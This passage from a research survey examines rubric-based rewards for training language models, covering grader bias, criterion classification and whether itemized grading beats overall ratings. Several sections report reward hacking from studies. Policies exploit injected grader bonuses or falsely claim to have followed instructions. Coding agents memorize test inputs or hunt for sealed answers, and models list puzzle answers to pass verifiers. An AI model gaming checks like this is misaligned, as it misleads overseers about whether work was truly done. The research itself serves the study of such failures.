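Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces a feature that tends to appear in good answers even before the policy optimizes for that feature directly. Self-praise tended to appear in poor answers, so it took much longer to become common.

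The rule is based on only six runs, though, and a follow-up weakens it. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and their figures don't support their conclusion that the relationship held. At 0.3, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than favored words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but hacking began later, at step 316 compared with step 133 for favored words. The order was wrong at 1.0 too. The two runs used different datasets, so other differences may have delayed hacking in the format run. Format was also harder to produce. When asked outright for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

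CHERRL provides only limited evidence about rubrics in general. The researchers added the bias themselves, and a single phrase earned as much as half of all the quality points available, so the experiment shows what a biased grader leads to but not how biased ordinary graders are. The bonus also bypassed the criteria. If someone added 0.5 for the word "empower" to a reward that checks maths answers, a policy would presumably learn to write "empower" there too. The case for counting rubrics as judgment therefore also depends on AI graders having such biases without anyone adding them.

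Even here, "true quality" is a judgment, because the clean score comes from an AI grader. Two of the researchers marked responses from 24 sampled training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the grader's by 0.095 on average. That is close enough to track a large bonus.

### Biases that nobody added

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether AI models naturally favor their own responses when grading. They turned the programmatic checks in IFEval and the unit tests in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, into yes/no criteria. Twelve AI models wrote responses and then marked them. Programs could establish which criteria each response failed, so the researchers could compare how often a grader wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

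On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 marked 97% of all items correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as other models' failing code. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120b and below 2 for most of the other graders. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve graders favored their own responses, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. Overall, self-preference was weaker with rubrics than when graders chose between two responses, and about as strong as when they gave a single direct rating.

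A general bias toward one model would largely cancel out in GRPO, because the same policy writes every response in a group. But the finding still matters, because it shows that an AI judge's marking can depend on who wrote the response, even when the criterion is as clear-cut as "no commas". In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference persisted in seven of eight AI judges when the researchers removed the rubric, and that it was no weaker, so the rubric had neither caused the bias nor reduced it.

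Graders also differ in strictness, which affects what the policy learns. For *Judging the Judges*, a Berkeley team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same medical rubrics but five different graders. The untrained model scored 25.7% on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, depending on the grader. The policies differed even more in response length. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, 16% of responses reached a 4,000-character limit when the grader had been Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 97% when it had been gpt-oss-120b.

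GPT-4o-mini had graded those HealthBench tests, so the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, regrade the same responses. Scores fell by 0.7 points for the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1 for the one trained with GPT-4o-mini, and 5.1 for the one trained with GPT-4o. One would expect the larger drops if the last two policies had partly learned to write responses that GPT models score highly.

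Some of the disagreements are hard to attribute to the rubric's wording. One training question asked whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion required a clear statement that nobody should, but the response concluded that overriding her refusal could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. The team set aside about a quarter of 25,600 training responses because the two graders disagreed strongly, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those.

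However, these graders used implicit aggregation and gave only a single rating, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini missed the contradiction or noticed it and counted it as one fault in an otherwise good answer.

### What an item-by-item audit can settle

Defenders of rubrics can use that last point to support their case. If GPT-4o-mini had marked each criterion separately, readers could check its mark on the bone marrow item. If the mark was "met", anyone who had read the response could see that it was wrong without judging the rest of the answer. Readers can dispute a rating of 4.99 only by offering a different rating. Separate marks also revealed the Django error, because the grader had given different marks on criteria that the same line of code decided.

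People can dispute a rubric's criteria as well as the marks. Reviewers for *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found errors in the expert-written rubrics for 3 of 45 finance questions. One rubric's figure for Tesla's automotive sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 was inconsistent with the related figures beside it, and one analyst recognized it as the third quarter's. The mistake could be found through arithmetic, which would not have revealed a mistake in a bare score of 7 out of 10.

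Some projects make such disputes part of writing a rubric. In *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents write software documentation, one AI model audits the criteria another has written. The two exchange arguments about the evidence, then revise or remove any criterion they can't justify. The longest exchange the researchers inspected had 28 messages after the opening audit. On 21 tasks, the finished rubrics covered about 89% of what the software's maintainers had independently asked for, weighted by priority. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed the finished criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as valid.

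Marking each criterion separately also lets researchers repair a reward during training. Yin and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in each criterion's marks came from real differences between responses, and dropped a criterion when they weren't confident enough that the share was at least half. Across five test sets, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 30.6% to 33.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter one from 43.9% to 47.5%. Researchers can also average five overall ratings of the same response, but they can't remove the part of the judgment that varies from one rating to the next.

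The strength of this reply depends partly on whether anyone carries out the audit. Each training run in *Judging the Judges* involved 6,400 responses with at least seven criteria each, so marking each criterion separately would have produced at least 44,800 marks, far too many for people to read. *Autorubric* requires its graders to give a reason for every mark, which helps a reviewer who samples a few, but it warns that these reasons may be rationalizations. Some disputes also can't be settled by calculation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) could explain little of why doctors disagreed about particular cases.

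A hacked reward can also be caught without separate marks. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the responses, rubrics and total scores from their six hacked runs, but no marks on individual criteria and no information about the bias. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average.

The reply establishes that rubric rewards are easier to correct than overall ratings, which is an advantage, but it doesn't show that they belong with outcome rewards. A reward can be easier to correct and still depend on judgment, just as a court's rulings still depend on judgment when it publishes reasons that make them easier to appeal.

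### Writing an opinion out as criteria

If a rubric can be an itemized opinion, it should be possible to write out a pure judgment reward as a rubric. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried this in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They took reward models trained on people's choices and searched for rubrics that would reproduce the models' preferences.

In a method called ARGO, one AI model writes candidate rubrics, and a second model uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores well if the second model's probability of preferring the first response in a pair is close to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to write rubrics that score well, and its next prompt includes feedback on its earlier attempts.

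The researchers applied this to two reward models: one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The ordinary users' rubric ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and described usable content such as code or lists as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." It also favored answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' rubric put more weight on following instructions exactly, avoiding invented details and keeping refusals brief. A third reward model, for web pages, gave more weight to appearance than function, and scored a page with broken buttons above another because its layout was better.

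The match was good but far from complete. For the ordinary users, the rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs not used in training, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on the users' own choices instead of the reward model's gave about 64% agreement, probably because individual choices are noisier.

The search also moved some of the judgment from the rubric's text back to the grader. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had elaborate rules that capped the score for certain faults, and later ones had percentage weights. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of these rules and weights and left it to the grader to combine the criteria.

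This is a problem for anyone who classifies rewards by their format. The ordinary users' preference for confident answers was still a matter of opinion after ARGO took it from a reward model and put it into a list. A policy trained on that list would still be learning to suit those users' tastes. However, a developer can now read the list and object to an item. Sodhi and colleagues say they don't yet know whether deleting the item would remove the behavior from a trained policy.

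## The case for classifying each criterion separately

One rubric can include both "the final answer is 42" and "the tone is kind". A program can check the first by comparing two numbers, but the second requires judgment. Classifying the whole rubric as either an outcome reward or a judgment therefore misdescribes one of the criteria. An alternative is to treat "rubric" as the name of a format, like "exam", and classify each criterion separately. This fits Remark 1 from Gunjal and colleagues, whose formula can describe either kind of reward.

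*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) calls a criterion mechanical if a computer can work out from the text of a response whether the response meets it. Criteria about word counts, forbidden terms and arithmetic are mechanical. Semantic criteria, such as relevance or the quality of the reasoning, need a reader. For mechanical criteria, the paper's grader is supposed to write a short Python program, run it, and base its marks on the output.

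This division does not depend on how strict a criterion is. Liu and Wang also label each criterion as a hard rule, which a response must not break, or a principle, which it can satisfy to varying degrees. "Do not blame the customer" could be a hard rule, but a word search could not determine whether a response broke it. In their training data, 56% of the criteria were hard rules, and the grader ran a program in 58.9% of its marking sessions. Neither figure is the share of criteria that a program marked.

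The grading method can affect what a policy learns. Liu and Wang also trained a policy with a rival grader that compares two responses against a rubric and picks the better one. Of the graders of that type, it was the most accurate at predicting people's preferences. But the policy began to state that it had followed its instructions, and it scored below its starting point on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether instructions were followed. A grader that only reads a response may accept a closing claim that the answer has fewer than 100 words, even when a program that counts the words would reject it.

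Classifying criteria separately works only if each one gets its own score. This rules out implicit aggregation, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, because it produces only a single overall rating from 1 to 10.

### A logic experiment with both kinds of criterion

A 2026 experiment, *Rubric as Reward*, used both kinds of criterion in one rubric for logic questions. Software could check three of the five criteria: whether the final answer was right, whether each step was valid according to Z3 (a program that tests logical statements), and whether the response had the required format. Judgment was needed to decide whether the response used the premises and whether its reasoning was complete.

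The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, under five reward conditions. They tested it on 166 hard questions from two datasets, FOLIO and ProntoQA, which ask whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The best condition, which rewarded machine-checkable criteria arranged as a rubric, reached 51.8% accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline (86 correct answers against 75). The standard error of one score on 166 questions is about 3.9 points, so chance could explain much of that gap.

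Conditions with nearly the same accuracy scored quite differently on individual criteria. Training raised scores on the checkable criteria but lowered them on those that required judgment, which the researchers call an "optimization tax". A single total can hide this tradeoff. Suppose all five criteria count equally, the three checked ones each rise from 50% to 60%, and the two judged ones each fall from 70% to 60%. The total rises from 58% to 60%, which looks like a small improvement on every criterion.

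The researchers also found that splitting the same checks into explicit criteria worked better than rewarding them as one composite. Listing the criteria can't explain this by itself, because a weighted sum is the same whether or not its parts are listed. The composite must have used different weights or a different rule. If it gave a reward only when every check passed, for example, the separate marks may have helped by giving partial credit. This slightly complicates the case for classifying each criterion separately, because the way the marks are combined matters as well as how each criterion is marked.

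These results are hard to interpret from the abstract, which doesn't describe the five conditions or give a score for each. It also omits the weights, the size of the decline in the judged criteria, who or what marked them, and whether any run was repeated. The most serious gap is whether the judged criteria earned any reward in the conditions where they declined. If they earned none, the missing reward may explain the decline, and an unrewarded checkable criterion might have declined just as much.

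Different checked criteria can also have different effects. *Logic-Verified GRPO* compared two rewards using the same model and datasets. The share of "unknown" conclusions the model recognized fell from 41.7% to 38.9% when only the final answer was rewarded, but rose to 55.6% with graded credit for the steps that Z3 confirmed. Overall accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with both rewards. The percentages for "unknown" conclusions would fit a set of only 36 questions, in which case the decline was one answer and the improvement was five.

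### Matching the marking to the criterion

Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) built this classification into the reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to answer questions about images. Each criterion in their rubrics has a tag, and for a verifiable criterion the tag names the program that checks it. The team supplied programs for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. A criterion that no program can check counts as fuzzy.

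Suppose a question about an image asks when a train leaves, and the right answer is 18:15. A language model copies the departure time from the response, and a program compares it with 18:15. The language model never sees the right answer, so it can't copy that by mistake. It never sees the image either, so it can't fill in an answer that the response left out. For a fuzzy criterion, the same model compares the response with a written reference and awards no credit, half credit or full credit.

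A rubric writer could easily abuse such tags by having the language model decide whether the response describes a scene correctly, then having a program confirm that the model answered "yes". Yu and colleagues forbid this by requiring the program to check a value taken from the response, not a judgment made by the language model. The yes/no criteria that *Compute as Teacher* calls "verifiable" would not qualify under this rule.

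The rubric reward did better than a reward for the final answer alone on each of three collections of training questions. From a starting average of 73.5 over 15 tests, the rubric reward reached 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on the three collections, while the final-answer reward reached 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The researchers chose the best saved version of each policy by its average on those same tests, which inflates the scores for both methods. The rubrics also added partial credit and extra criteria, so these gains don't show how much the routing contributed.

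The team's ablations, which change one part of the grader at a time, are more informative about that. The researchers took 1,000 ordinary responses and constructed 1,000 bad ones, 250 each of four kinds. The bad responses either never gave a final answer, were irrelevant, were wrong but plausible, or were adversarial, meaning designed to win undeserved credit. Irrelevant responses rarely fooled any version of the grader. The last three columns below show how often each version gave undeserved credit to the other three kinds.

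| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With access to the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With access to the right answers | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Without the checking programs | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the programs made no real difference on ordinary responses, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. A policy would be more likely to find it during training, because each undeserved reward makes the kind of response that earned it more common.

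The full system's results also show a weakness in the tags. On adversarial responses, it gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of verifiable criteria and 13.7% of fuzzy ones. On the other three kinds of bad response, undeserved credit was less common on the verifiable criteria. The weak point is probably the language model that copies the value from the response. In one attack, the response presents a complicated formula and claims that it simplifies to the desired result, but never states that result. If the language model supplies the missing number, the program will correctly confirm a value that the response never contained.

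The grader also has to follow the tags. It chose the right way to mark a criterion 82.0% of the time before the team trained it, and 100% of the time afterward. In the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues, by contrast, a single criterion could be scored half by a check and half by opinion.

### Where a criterion comes from

Chen and colleagues classify criteria by their source instead. They distinguish three classes:

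- **Task-grounded** criteria come from the request, including its explicit limits and what the user expects without saying so.
- **Behavior-grounded** criteria come from what models have done, such as past errors or differences between two responses.
- **Knowledge-grounded** criteria come from outside sources that apply across many tasks, such as reference databases, statutes and professional guidelines.

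"Grounded" here refers only to the origin of a criterion. It doesn't tell us whether facts or opinions determine the mark, and it's easy to invent examples of both in every class:

| Source | A program can mark it | It needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Has no more than 150 words | Answers the question the user meant to ask |
| Past behavior | Does not repeat a whole sentence | Does not give an overview in place of an answer |
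| Outside knowledge | Gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C | Follows the spirit of the safety guidelines |

Existing rewards also combine source and marking in unexpected ways. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes a reward that uses fixed rules rather than expert judgment to check each step a model takes when it applies guidelines on bias in medical studies. This reward raised F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by as much as 6.5% over a reward that checked only the outcome.

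In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), by contrast, a model marks the "factual" criteria, which cover the accuracy of intermediate and final results and seem suited to checking by a program. In *V-Rubrics*, a model marks every one of the short yes/no items without seeing the image, even though many of them concern what an image shows. The rubrics in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) give hard rules and principles separate weights, but one model marks both.

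Classifying a criterion by its source and by how it is marked helps to find different mistakes. If a law changes, a criterion based on the old law is wrong even if a program marks it reliably. A grader can also misread a response and mark it incorrectly against a criterion from a good source. The marking matters more for deciding whether a reward depends on someone's opinion of the response, because the source was settled before the response existed.

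### The checked share of the weight

Once every criterion has a tag, it's tempting to describe a rubric by a single figure:

checked share = weight of the criteria that programs mark / total weight

Suppose a teacher asks for a note to parents. Three classes of 14 pupils were due to visit a museum, and the trip has moved to another day. The rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Marked by |
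|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of pupils as 42 | 3 | program |
| Has no more than 150 words | 2 | program |
| Opens with "Dear parents" | 1 | program |
| Has a kind tone | 2 | grader |
| Makes clear what parents need to do | 2 | grader |

Programs mark 6 of the rubric's 10 points, so its checked share is 60%. The rubric is closer to an outcome reward than to a judgment reward by that measure.

Now suppose the policy writes four notes, all with the right number, length and opening. One note is kind and clear, one is only kind, one is only clear, and one is neither. They score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the teacher deletes the three criteria checked by programs, the scores become 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the advantages stay the same. Those three criteria carry 60% of the weight but don't affect what the policy learns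 from these notes.

Earlier in training, the same rubric could work quite differently. Suppose two of the four notes get the number wrong, so the notes earn 6, 6, 3 and 3 points from the programs, and 4, 2, 4 and 2 from the grader. The program points have a variance of 2.25 and the grader points a variance of 1. Because the two sets of points are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum, 3.25, and the programs account for about 69% of it. Once the policy has learned to get the number right every time, their share falls to zero, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

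Trivial checks can also inflate the checked share. If programs marked six more one-point items that every note already meets, such as "is in English", the share would rise from 60% to 75% (12 points out of 16). GRPO would cancel the extra points, because every note would earn them.

Tyagi and colleagues found that many important rubric criteria were either already met by the policy's responses or still out of its reach, so those criteria couldn't distinguish between responses. They kept the original weights for evaluation but shifted the training weights towards criteria on which the current responses differed. Training then reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

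Yu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they chose their training questions. They had the untrained model answer each question eight times and kept only questions where at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. In one collection, only 9,551 of 38,870 questions passed this filter. The checked share of the weight therefore describes the rubric as written, and measuring how much the checks affect training requires the marks on actual responses throughout the run.

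### Models that game outcome checks

A checked criterion that influences training may still check the wrong thing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that reward hacking can grow when an automated check accepts some wrong responses, because a policy can get more reward by producing those responses more often.

Software tests show how large the gap can become. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while the researchers withheld a second set that used the features together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter them in a single query. The specification already required everything in the hidden tests.

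Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was usually larger on larger projects, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent might build each feature honestly but fail to make the features work together. Still, whatever the agents intended, the visible tests were a poor guide to whether the software worked.

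Gui (2026) found more direct evidence that models look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, nearly every model tested tried to recover the sealed-off answers to hard coding problems, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied answer checks with logic puzzles about trains. The model is told what several trains look like and which ones are eastbound, and has to find the rule. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the answers, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on. An ordinary check accepts this list because the list gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

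To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and reran the same answer. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. Across all the models tested, they found 40 of these shortcuts in the 10 easier puzzle levels and 458 in the 10 harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of GPT-5's answers were lists written to look like rules, with each car named individually.

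Models not trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts. Those models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming check. In the copy trained with the ordinary check, a gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept widening, while the other copy's gap stayed near zero.

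The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows a limit of classifying criteria by how they are scored. Both checks were programs that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response, so both would have been tagged "verifiable", even though only one of them led the model to cheat.

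## Whether itemizing makes grading more accurate

A rubric is more than an overall judgment in a different format if marking separate criteria brings a grader's verdicts closer to the truth, or at least to expert opinion. The cleanest test uses fixed responses, before any policy has trained on the scores and learned what the grader scores highly. It is hard to know which response is better, so Gunjal and colleagues had a model deliberately damage good answers. Other researchers have relied on people's preferences, experts' grades, or prompts that ask for better and worse work, and their results differ widely.

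### Lawyers with and without rubrics

The worst result for rubrics comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to redraft an indemnification clause in the client's favor. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the same level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer so that one unusually good or bad draft could not decide the result.

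Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience graded the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each pair. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers pooled the judgments on each task, ranked the three levels, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the ranking matched the intended order. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random rankings. Its mean was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

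The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling judgments widens the gap. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task, and if 17 people each had an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. With a 54% chance each, the majority would be right only about 63% of the time. So the 0.908 figure is for a panel of lawyers, while a single lawyer comparing two answers was wrong about a third of the time.

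The rubrics did badly mostly because their items didn't distinguish between the answers. In about three-quarters of comparisons between two levels on one criterion, both answers earned the same points. Excellent answers earned more points than good ones 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time. The researchers examined 84 items and found that 80% corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A legal memo can mention every relevant provision and still contain bad reasoning about them.

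Eight AI graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, deductions were a large part of the problem. The average positive points it gave rose with answer quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The AI graders deducted points for every occurrence of a fault, so longer answers had more chances to lose points. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

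### Objections to the legal experiment

Length is a serious problem for the other side of the comparison, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. A lawyer who simply preferred long answers would have looked like a good judge of quality.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one so that it was now longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers' simple model treats the win rate as 50% plus a contribution from quality, Q, and a contribution from length, L, that changes sign when the lengths are reversed:

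before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. If the answers had been equally long, lawyers would have picked the excellent one about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of pairs and the follow-up didn't test rubric scores. Length may also be part of quality, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis. Even so, the original gap looks much less impressive after this adjustment.

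Nagl (2026) raises two other objections in *SoK*, a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers. The first is that Yang and colleagues' prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. The second is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers.

Yang and colleagues partly answer the objection about qualities moving together. They also generated answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and had GPT-5.4 grade 1,500 pairs. It favored the better answer 58% of the time when it compared the two answers and 45% when it used rubrics, a gap similar to the one for neighboring levels in the original experiment. But no lawyers graded these pairs. The objection about validation is harder to answer, because poor rubrics could produce the same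 result, and Yang and colleagues accept that different rubrics might have done better.

### Who writes the rubric

Other experiments show how much the choice of rubric matters. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already marked the better one. They kept only difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long. Two annotators then wrote yes/no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

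AI graders judged each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

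A grader's own rubric helped in every row, but usually by only a few points, while the human rubric added at least 22 more. Sampling more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per question.

For all five methods of generating rubrics, more than half of the criteria the models wrote matched no human criterion, and the models' lists included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that assumed 3% and penalized the one that asked.

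These figures overstate what a rubric would add on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose many of the pairs for their misleading appearance. The human rubrics and preferences may also reflect the same tastes. Plenty of users would rather have a clearly labelled estimate at 3% than another question. The models also had to write their criteria from the instruction alone. In the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, models that could draw on reference answers wrote rubrics that did about as well as human ones.

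Even with the right rubric, the best graders were wrong on about 15% of the pairs. In one case, a grader noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Rubrics that make a grader worse

A rubric can also lower accuracy. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested graders on JudgeBench, which has difficult pairs of answers in areas such as maths and coding, and on PPE, a collection of human preferences from a public chatbot site. These are the results with GPT-4o as both rubric writer and grader:

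| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| From the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| From the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone lowered its grading accuracy by about 12 points on both tests. Ties may explain part of the drop, since a response wins only if its total is higher, and two decent answers can easily both meet every item on a generic list. Using sample answers to write the rubrics helped a great deal on JudgeBench, but on PPE GPT-4o still did slightly better with no rubric.

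The refinement method starts with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, a model splits that criterion into narrower ones. The method then drops near-duplicate criteria and any that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Finally, it sets the weights so that criteria that tend to agree aren't overcounted.

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, exp(−S/2), where S compares the useful signal in the rubric with its noise. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria. Each favors the better response by an average amount μ, each has noise with variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

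S = mμ² / (σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

Ten criteria give ten times the S of one if their noise is independent (ρ = 0), but only 1.8 times as much if ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of criteria can give more than twice the S of one. A long list whose items all reflect the same impression of the answer is therefore little better than a short one. A criterion that tends to favor the worse response has a negative μ and reduces the total signal, so a longer rubric can make a grader less accurate.

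The sample answers came partly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-4o may also have learned something about the questions from them. *RubricRAG* (2026) instead gave models human rubrics for similar questions. The resulting rubrics made AI graders better at picking good responses, but they contained more overlapping items and were still worse than human rubrics.

### A search engine's rubrics

The clearest gain on realistic data comes from Yuanbao Search, Tencent's AI search engine, which chooses a set of web documents for a model to use in writing an answer. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had people choose the better of two document sets for each of 2,000 queries. An AI grader agreed with their choices 68.7% of the time when it scored usefulness directly, and 79.3% of the time when it had a rubric for each query.

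To create each rubric, three AI models searched the web and answered the query. The system extracted criteria from their answers and merged them, and a model then used the search engine's top 15 documents to make the criteria more specific. For a query about a new tablet, "performance" might become a particular speed increase over the last generation. The system also checked factual claims in the criteria against search results.

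The researchers then removed one part of the rubric at a time. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the negative criteria, which accounted for more than half of the gain. It fell to 74.3% without the specific criteria from retrieved documents, and to 77.7% with one model instead of three. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered it only to 79.0%, a difference of about six pairs in 2,000.

Negative criteria probably matter so much here because a set of documents can cover everything the user needs and still include an outdated page that contradicts the rest. The search rubric deducts a set amount if a given fault is present, whereas the legal rubrics deduct points for each occurrence. This difference may be why deductions helped one grader and misled the other.

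However, the rubric also gave the grader information from several web searches, which the grader without a rubric didn't have. Lu and colleagues didn't test a grader that received the same information as ordinary text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from breaking the judgment into items.

### The same grader, overall and item by item

In their survey, Chen and colleagues write that breaking instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models". The advantage over a grader that gives only an overall score is less consistent. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared overall and itemized scoring with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as graders. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders put all the responses in the same order and about 0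 when their orders are unrelated.

One dataset had 50 instructions with five responses each. Three experts gave every response an overall score and answered yes/no questions about it. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.536 on overall scores and 0.464 on the yes/no questions when it answered each question separately. When it answered all the questions for a response at once, agreement on them fell to 0.167 because it said "yes" far too often. Llama showed the same pattern.

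Results on student essays were mixed. On an argumentative essay with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o was given examples and context, and its agreement with people was 0.437 on the overall score and 0.472 to 0.554 on the separate traits. On an essay about a source text, its agreement was 0.695 overall and 0.639 to 0.698 on the traits.

We can't tell from these figures whether overall or itemized scores are closer to real quality, because the researchers compared each kind of AI score with the same kind of human score. The experts' overall scores and checklist totals for the 250 responses agreed at only 0.534, so the two measure somewhat different things even when the same people do the grading.

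An itemized mark may not depend entirely on the response, either. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the text of rubrics alone, and these could partly predict an AI grader's marks without seeing any response. This could happen even if the grading were accurate, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. A more worrying result is that graders often kept the same decision when the researchers reversed the criterion or the response.

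### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

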